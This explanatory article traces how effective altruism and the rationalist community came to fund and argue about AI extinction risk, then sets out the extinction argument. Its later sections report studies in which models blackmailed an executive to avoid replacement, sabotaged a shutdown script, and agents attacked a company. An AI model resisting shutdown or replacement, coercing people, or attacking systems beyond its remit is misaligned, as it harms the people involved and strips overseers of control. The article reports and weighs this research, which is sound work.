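# Effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI extinction risk: the arguments, the company boards and the scrutiny

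## What effective altruism and the rationalist community are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to choose the causes, donations and careers that do the most good, counting everyone's interests impartially. The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members want to reason well, and they have worried about artificial intelligence from the start. Both movements took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and they share many people and some donors. Members of both helped to found, fund and staff OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In 2026, Trump administration officials began to attack effective altruism by name.

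### Effective altruism

Effective altruists compare how much good different charities do with the same money, a comparison few donors make. Suppose, with invented figures, that one charity prevents a child's death for every $5,000 it spends and another for every $50,000. A donor with $50,000 can prevent ten deaths or one. Effective altruists hold that the donor should prevent the ten, even if those children live on another continent and the one lives in her own town. Many also count the suffering of animals, and some count people who are not yet born.

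*Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists what members ask about a proposal: how many people it helps, whether anyone else is working on it, whether it would happen anyway without the money, and whether it works when tested. The movement's shorthand for a good cause is "important, neglected, and tractable". Neglect matters because a grant that replaces another donor's money achieves nothing extra, however good the programme. This is also why members take up unusual causes. Olvera, a member, mentions research on how much insects feel, though she says it does not attract her. The danger from AI was once a similar case, a possibly enormous problem that very few people worked on.

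Organisations in effective altruism specialise in different parts of the work. GiveWell evaluates charities, mostly in global health, and recommends a few. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income. 80,000 Hours advises on careers. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants mainly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and supports local groups, but it does not direct the movement, which has no leader. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counts more than 70 organisations that evaluate charities or raise money for them, most with fewer than five full-time staff.

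A member may only make a monthly donation, or may change profession or take up "earning to give", which is taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Olvera cites GiveWell's own estimate that the donations it directed have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children. She also credits the movement with early funding for campaigns to build more housing in American cities and with work to get lead out of paint.

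### The rationalist community

Rationalists start from a question about thinking. They want true beliefs, which they call epistemic rationality, and they want to act in ways that achieve their aims, which they call instrumental rationality. Their main tool is Bayesian probability: a person holds each belief with a stated degree of confidence and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. In terms of odds,

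new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false).

Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance puts the odds at 1 to 9. If she then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Rationalists' habit of assigning probabilities to all kinds of claims, including claims about the end of the world, comes from this way of reasoning. They also try to check whether their probabilities are reliable. About seven in ten of the claims to which a person gives a 70% chance should turn out true. LessWrong's surveys of its readers have included questions that test this.

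Members of the community communicate largely in writing, and their main online meeting places are LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex. They also hold regular meetups, and the group in the San Francisco Bay Area is especially close-knit, with some members sharing houses. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also created LessWrong, works on the dangers of AI.

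The plainest difference between the rationalist community and effective altruism is moral, since reasoning well does not by itself tell anyone whose interests to serve. An excellent rationalist can give nothing away, and someone who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities may never have heard of Bayes's rule. In practice the two groups read many of the same writers and share a liking for numbers and a readiness to follow an argument to a conclusion that outsiders find bizarre. They overlap most on AI, though some members of each group do not consider themselves part of the other.

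### Terms used in the debate over AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Extinction risk from AI is the narrower risk that AI systems cause the death of all humans. People who discuss it usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

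Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It often accompanies fear of AI, but someone who expects dangerous AI systems within ten years has reason enough to worry for the sake of people already alive.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duty to its stated mission, and on many nonprofit boards they choose their own successors. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

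### Size and make-up

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. The best evidence on who they are is the *EA Survey 2024*, which had 2,078 respondents and was run by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement. Of the respondents, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women and 75% identified as white. Their average age was 32.4. The median age has risen from 25 in 2014 to 31, and more than half of respondents now have full-time jobs, so describing effective altruism as a student movement is out of date. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre, 7.3% as libertarians and 4.5% on the right. Nolan and Forlini (2026) repeat several of these figures in the Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, but credit the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, which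 only published the results.

It is uncertain how well these respondents represent the rest of the movement. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, a methods page for the survey, notes that non-response is high and that there is no complete count to check a sample against. The survey's analysts suspect that people loosely connected to the movement answer less often. There must be many such people, since Moore estimates that about 86,000 donors gave through the movement's organisations in 2025, though the estimate may count some of them twice. The movement seems to be growing again after the bad years that followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor. CEA reported that 25% more people engaged with its programmes in 2025.

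The evidence on rationalists is thinner. Screwtape's *2023 Survey Results* (2024) reports 558 responses to a volunteer-run census of LessWrong, from people with an average age of 30.5. The same series drew 3,083 responses in 2016 and 61 in 2020, swings that surely reflect who advertised the survey, and where, far more than any change in the community. *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis* reports that men were 87.2% of respondents in 2014 and 83.5% in 2016, and suggests that the figure fell partly because the 2016 survey also sought out readers of related blogs. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* had 5,975 participants. Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025) accepts either readership as a fair approximation of the rationalist community. That is practical, but it counts anyone who reads a popular blog and completes a survey as a rationalist.

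### How much of effective altruism is about AI

Among members' priorities in the 2024 survey, AI risks shared first place with global health and poverty. About 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. AI risks received the top rating from 35% of respondents, global health and poverty from 30%, and animal welfare from 21%. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that respondents would, on average, give 36.6% of the movement's resources to causes that help people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to animals and 10.0% to other causes. (These averages cover slightly different sets of answers, so they add up to more than 100%.) The longtermist share includes pandemics and nuclear war, so AI's share must be less than 35.0%.

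Engagement with the movement predicted these answers better than any other characteristic. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The highly engaged are also far more likely to work full time on a cause, so an outsider who meets effective altruists through their organisations will meet people keener on AI than the average sympathiser. If loosely attached people do skip the survey, its figures overstate the priority given to AI by the wider group who donate or agree with the movement's ideas.

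The money tells a different story from the ratings. Moore's rough breakdown for 2025 is as follows.

| | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | about $2bn | about $1bn | about $490m | about $490m |
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 100% | 40% |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
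| Climate, other and unknown | 10% | 5% | 0% | 30% |

Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, uses this kind of accounting in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He grants that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but says it is false to equate the movement with AI safety, since global health and development has received much more money for many years. He is right about the totals, but the share for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to about 30% in one year and depends heavily on one institution. Coefficient Giving directed half of its $1bn to such risks, which is $500m of the roughly $600m that the whole network moved to them. A person who works on AI safety with the movement's money therefore most likely gets it from Coefficient Giving.

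### What "an EA" can mean

Neither movement has a membership list, so people may call someone "an EA" based on self-description, employment, funding or shared belief.

The surveys rely on self-description. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invites anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or is at all engaged with its community, "however loosely", and Screwtape's *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* includes people who consider themselves only adjacent to the rationalists. This lets people speak for themselves, but a label can become a liability, and people can drop it without changing their minds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a key figure in effective altruism's early days, according to AFP, and now keeps his distance from it. His denial is evidence about whether he accepts the label, but his views have to be established separately.

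Employment is easier to verify. Someone who works for CEA or GiveWell works for an organisation at the movement's core, whatever her private beliefs. A job at an AI company is much weaker evidence. Nolan and Forlini write that many adherents have gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those companies also employ thousands of people who have no interest in the movement.

Funding records need interpretation. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) objects that being "an EA funder" is a matter of degree, because all sorts of foundations support charities that effective altruists also like. Even Coefficient Giving now raises a growing share of its money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The direction of the money also matters, since giving to a movement is different from living on its grants.

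A woman who sends GiveWell $200 a month for bednets may have no interest in AI. She gives money through the movement and agrees with its ethics of charity. She may or may not call herself an effective altruist, but if she does, the statement "EAs fear extinction from AI" is false of her. GiveWell sent all of its $490m to global health in 2025, so donors like her are not unusual.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has warned since leaving Google in 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity. He reached that view after decades in the field, without belonging to either movement. Counting him as an effective altruist would mean defining effective altruists as people who fear AI extinction, and that definition would include most Americans. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys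 humanity. The definition would also exclude many members. Olvera regards those who put the chance of extinction above 50% as a loud minority even among people who work on AI safety, though she bases this on her own circles and gives no count.

A researcher may take a grant from Coefficient Giving to study how language models fail, yet reject the label. Olvera describes this type of researcher in general terms, saying that many people now enter AI safety through the field's own training programmes because they care about AI, and work on computer chips or cybersecurity. The grant does not show that such a researcher expects extinction or cares about impartial ethics, but it gives her a reason to keep the funder content, so rejecting the label does not settle whether she is independent. A dominant funder can also steer a whole field by its choice of projects, even if no one it pays shares its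 outlook.

These distinctions determine what would count as evidence in the political dispute. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argues that organisations tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation, AFP reports. Grant records can confirm or refute a financial tie for each organisation. They can't help if "tied" means sharing a fear of AI, a definition that would also place Hinton in the complex.

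## How the two movements came to focus on AI extinction

The rationalist community grew out of a group of people who in the 1990s looked forward to machines smarter than humans. Some of them then came to fear such machines. Effective altruism came from a philosopher's argument about famine. The two groups began to mix around 2007, and by 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made AI a priority.

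### From transhumanism to LessWrong

Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. In the 1990s many of them argued by email, mainly on the Extropians mailing list, about freezing the dead, copying minds into computers and building superintelligence. The regulars included the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager.

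Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help build it, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he assumed that a mind much smarter than ours would also know better what is right. Once he dropped that assumption, it seemed that a superintelligence might kill everyone while pursuing its own aim, and that rushing to build one was reckless. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) dates the institute's change of mission to 2005, though Yudkowsky had by then been writing for a few years about how to make AI "friendly". From 2006 the institute held a regular conference, the Singularity Summit, with early funding from the investor Peter Thiel. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

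Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the same questions. The institute sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote from 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts, including hundreds on how to reason, to a new site, LessWrong. He had written them partly because he kept meeting people who, he thought, dismissed the danger from AI through careless thinking, so the rationalist community cared about AI from the beginning.

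Few people at either institute had a background in technical AI research, and Campos and Schiff report the criticism that the institutes' concepts might therefore not fit real systems. Many of the concepts spread anyway, and researchers still use "alignment" and "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with the university's philosophy faculty, while MIRI stayed open.

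### From famine relief to careers advice

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He argued that anyone in that position ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. He also argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries ought to give up comforts to save strangers abroad.

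Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell in 2007 because they could find little evidence about which charities achieved anything. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and its pledge at first covered only charities that fight poverty in poor countries. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 and named it after the approximate length of a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed later that year as a legal entity for both Oxford groups, and its founders chose the movement's name while setting it up.

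None of these organisations was founded to work on AI. But their founders had committed to working on whatever would do the most good, so anyone with a good enough argument could persuade them to take up a different cause.

### Where the groups met

In Oxford, some people belonged to both circles. Ord, for instance, worked at Bostrom's institute and ran Giving What We Can.

The American history is better documented because Karnofsky wrote an account of it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalls that in GiveWell's first year he met people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas. He calls them "pre-effective-altruists" because the term "effective altruism" did not yet exist and altruism was not clearly their main interest. He liked their explicit way of reasoning and read Overcoming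 Bias for pleasure, but he thought they overestimated what they could accomplish and doubted that he should change his plans on their advice.

Karnofsky always took the subject itself seriously. In a 2010 blog post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the topic. He didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate, but he planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit. Meanwhile, rationalists were becoming interested in charity. LessWrong published an article on effective giving in mid-2010 and held a competition for the best essay on efficient charity later that year.

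Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, argued its case to Karnofsky at length. In the transcript (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Tallinn asks for practical safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it began to behave unexpectedly. By 2014, the two groups had a conference in common, the Effective Altruism Summit. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky says that most of what he knows of Karnofsky's views on existential risk comes from the summit.

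### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky, 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*). The institute wanted to work out in theory which goals would make a superintelligence serve human interests once it was switched on. Karnofsky argued that this plan would almost certainly fail. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's proof, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually go wrong when nobody can test them first.

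Karnofsky proposed a design he considered safer, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with the alternatives and likely consequences. Google Maps, his example of a tool, compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he saw no reason why a very powerful AI system could not be a tool. He thought such a system would have no motive to deceive anyone, and that people could use it to study how to build an agent safely. He argued that the institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging work on agents with the right goals.

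Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory, and that security measures to stop such people would be more useful.

His other complaints were about the organisation, which he thought had few achievements and few expert endorsements. Some supporters told him that even a minuscule chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected that argument and pointed out that the institute's own leaders seemed to reject it too. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that either the complaints were correct or the institute had not answered them in clear writing.

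### Why he changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky publicly reversed himself in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He wrote that the most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise shared the institute's worry. In 2012 he had assumed that experts had a strong counterargument they weren't bothering to state, which he guessed was something like his own distinction between tools and agents.

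He then looked for the counterargument. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to reject it. In January 2014 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a GiveWell project, began a brief investigation of the subject.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it was a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, several public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools.

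In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who had long worried about superintelligence. Reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterargument did not exist. He did not treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was too broad. He also came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. The inner workings of deep learning systems were hard to inspect, which undercut his hope that users could simply look at an AI system's reasoning.

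If experts have not considered an argument, that removes one reason to reject it but doesn't show that it is correct. Karnofsky acknowledged that his growing respect for effective altruists and his growing concern about AI had reinforced each other, so their agreement with him was not independent confirmation. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, though he considered his changing social circle a minor factor.

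However, one of his two main objections had never been a reason to worry less about AI. If even a superb team would probably fail to give a superintelligence safe goals, the institute's plan was poor but its fear was reasonable. Only his other objection, the argument about tools, offered reassurance, and it has become less convincing. Chatbots started as something like tools, but AI companies now sell agents that write and run software on their own. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions the incident in which OpenAI agents jointly attacked the software company Hugging Face over several days.

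Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10m in 2015. Karnofsky was just coming to see the importance of AI risk, and he wondered whether the attention of other donors had made it an unpromising cause. Open Philanthropy decided to help fund the institute's research grants, and then hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. Karnofsky also changed his estimate of how soon AI might transform society. In 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists, and he has described his change of mind as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take it up.

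### How much money followed

The early grants were small. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to students affiliated with a Stanford initiative who thought software engineers should have a summer course in AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, began with a cohort of five fellows and has since grown to around 100 per cohort. By its own count, over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

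No series of annual totals covers the whole period using one definition. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, collects the early estimates and adds up grants from public databases. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists what each of the main funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026, often as a best guess. In the table, figures for individual funders come from the funders themselves, except the 2022 figure, which is an estimate from the *Overview*.

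| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9m | All AI safety spending, as estimated by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | about $40m | Giving by effective altruists, as estimated by 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10m to $50m | All spending to reduce AI risk, as estimated by Toby Ord |
| 2022 | about $32m | The FTX Future Fund alone, February to August |
| 2023 | about $80m | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
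| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving alone |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving alone |
| 2025 | about $550m | Sum of the funders in the bulletin |
| 2026 | over $1bn | Coefficient Giving alone, projected |
| 2026 | about $1.8bn | Sum of the funders in the bulletin, projected |

The jump from 2023 to 2024 partly reflects a change in what the figures count. Coefficient Giving's $168m includes security work and "fieldbuilding", meaning courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field. Its technical safety team alone gave $46m in 2024 and $157m in 2025. On either measure, spending more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Moore's higher figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 also covers other catastrophic risks. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160m, supports Resolution, a new alignment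 research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which the *Overview* put at about $32m a year across four companies in 2023. It also omits some windfalls, such as the cryptocurrency worth $665m that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which was more than all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025.

It is harder to tell whether AI displaced other causes. An analysis in the comments to *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* finds that Open Philanthropy's grants for AI rose while its grants for other long-term risks stayed about level. That would suggest AI did not take money from causes such as pandemics, but the grant database it used may have lacked up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

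### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

MIRI spent most of the 2010s on mathematics. A typical paper, "Corrigibility" (2015), examined how to design an agent that would let its operators shut it down, even though almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. In it, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues considered several designs and found none that fully worked. Open Philanthropy, whose leader had once advised against donating to MIRI, gave it two-year grants of about $2.1m in 2019 and $7.7m in 2020.

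AI companies advanced far faster than this theory did. At the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders conceded that their main line of research had largely failed, and by 2023 they had concluded that human extinction was the default result of continued AI development. In January 2024 the institute announced that it now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI had been founded to hasten superintelligence, but it now wanted governments to agree internationally to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. This set it apart from the many people in both movements who hoped to make AI safer by working on it. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for stopping to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

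### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still published advice on many others. In March 2025 its chief executive announced that it would largely stop doing so. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) called it plausible that by 2030 companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The organisation would leave its old articles online and continue to list some jobs in other fields, but it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and less to build up effective altruism in general.

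The staff of 80,000 Hours defended the pivot to AI as an application of their existing values. They argued that laws and norms for AI were still unsettled, that they had too few people to cover AI properly along with everything else, and that other organisations could advise people who wanted to work on animal welfare or global poverty. They admitted that they were "taking a bet". *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by a member of the movement, set aside the merits and objected that the organisation had consulted nobody in public beforehand, even though the movement prizes openness. The objection has some force, because 80,000 Hours had long been a place where newcomers learned about all of effective altruism's causes.

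80,000 Hours has since moved its forecast slightly later. The current version of its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) replaces "by 2030" with "within the next decade", and a footnote says the organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability above one half. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grants wrote in 2026 that their own expected dates had instead moved earlier.

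### What the shift depended on

Effective altruists would probably have developed some interest in AI whatever Karnofsky decided. The Oxford founders worked alongside Bostrom, and people who look for large, neglected problems would eventually have noticed the rapid progress of AI in the 2010s. But the size and speed of the shift depended on a handful of people.

Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual leaders great weight in choosing causes, so one man's judgement mattered a great deal. By his own account, that judgement depended on how AI researchers received one book, *Superintelligence*, and on reports from one conference. He had predicted that the researchers would pan the book, and if they had, he would have had much better reason to stay a sceptic. Open Philanthropy might still have taken up the cause later, but it would have missed the years in which a small grant could start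 a programme like MATS.

The money also came from very few people. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Moskovitz and Tuna, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by Tallinn, together supplied over nine-tenths of the roughly $80m in the table. If either had withdrawn, much of the field would have had no other source of funding. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund found themselves in that position when it shut down in November 2022, nine months after it opened.

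This dependence appears to be easing. Coefficient Giving accounts for over 70% of the 2025 total in the *AI safety funder bulletin* but less than 60% of the total expected for 2026. One new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI and so has an obvious interest in the subject. The bulletin records no AI safety funding from the foundation in 2025 and forecasts $250m in 2026.

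## The argument that AI could end humanity

People who fear extinction from AI expect companies to build systems that are better than people at the kinds of work that bring power, and some of those systems to pursue goals that nobody intended. They do not usually imagine that the systems would hate humans. In this argument, a goal is just a result that a system steers towards in many different circumstances, so a chess program has the goal of winning whether or not it has feelings about the game.

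The argument has six premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform humans at most cognitive work and that make and carry out plans.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
5. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could overpower humanity.
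6. If AI speeds up AI research, people may have too little time to notice the problem and correct it.

The conclusion is that humans may permanently lose control of AI systems and die as a result. The premises do not establish how likely this is, and people who accept all six disagree widely about the probability.

### Companies will build systems that outperform people

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He worries about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people.

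He sees no reason why ability should stop at the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run millions of times faster. Companies also have a commercial reason to build systems that plan, because many useful jobs seem to require planning. Carlsmith's main doubt on this point was that companies might get by with collections of specialised programs. The spread of AI agents has weakened both that doubt and Karnofsky's argument about tools.

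In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden transformation. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to rearrange their work around a new technology and have good reason to be cautious where mistakes can kill people. They also warn against inferring too much from tests, since a model that passes a bar exam cannot necessarily do a lawyer's job.

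Their account of adoption is plausible for hospitals and courts but applies less well to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish training it. The extinction argument requires only that one company has powerful systems, whether or not the whole economy adopts them.

### High intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Nick Bostrom calls this premise the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence helps a system work out how to achieve its final goal but does not determine what that goal is. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess, as players try to do in a variant called suicide chess. A more intelligent version would lose more skilfully, but it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even after learning what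 humans mean by "good".

The thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, grants that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. The philosopher David Thorstad offers a reason to expect this. Language models learn a good deal about morality from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad reports that when he put this plan to GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot, it rejected the plan and gave the right moral reasons.

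However, a system can describe morality correctly and still act against it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model read company emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat.

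The researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The percentages don't show how often a model would blackmail someone outside a test. But the experiment shows that understanding morality doesn't ensure that a model will act morally, which is the gap in Thorstad's example.

### Almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

Suppose a company tells an AI system to run a factory as profitably as it can. The system will do better with more money, more computing power and more influence over suppliers, and it will achieve nothing if someone turns it off. The same applies to a system whose goal is to prove theorems or breed roses. A few intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with almost any final goal, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

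Thorstad replies that this idea conflates three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose all control over its future. The extinction argument depends on the strongest claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the weakest. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

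Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the premise on a mathematical footing in "Optimal policies tend to seek power" (2021). They imagine an agent that moves between positions and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a position as

power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V − R).

V is the total reward the agent would collect by following the best plan from that position. R is the reward for the position itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over all the rewards the agent might have. The first factor keeps the result finite when later rewards count almost as much as present ones.

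Turner and colleagues prove that a position with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and then choose between two other outcomes. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the agent must stay on to get the best outcome. If staying on let it choose among nine outcomes, staying on would be the better choice in nine-tenths of the possible assignments.

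Thorstad doubts that this kind of counting can predict behaviour. He imagines engineers replacing the "off" position with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless positions, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most ways of assigning rewards favour entering Dreamland. If agents behaved like that, engineers could protect everyone by building a Dreamland. If an intelligent agent would instead see that all the positions in Dreamland are much the same, the number of options does not determine what it does, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

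He also objects that the count treats every assignment of values as equally likely, although training is not random. He gives the example that he would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her, and listing the many other crimes he could commit against her does not make him more likely to commit one.

These objections undermine the theorem as a forecast, but not instrumental convergence in general. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks the claim often has little predictive value, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. But he finds it more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the kind of agent the extinction argument is about. Most people have no chance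 of ruling the world, so their lack of interest in doing so is weak evidence about a system that could.

Tests of whether AI models resist being shut down have had mixed results. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would turn off their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the resistance disappeared once they told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The models may therefore have been confused about which instruction to follow. A sufficiently powerful system that disabled its own off switch because it misunderstood an instruction would still be dangerous.

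### Training does not reliably install the intended goals

Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about other things. Whether an AI system has similar restraints depends on how its developers train it. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into its code, and they cannot then read its goals from the numbers.

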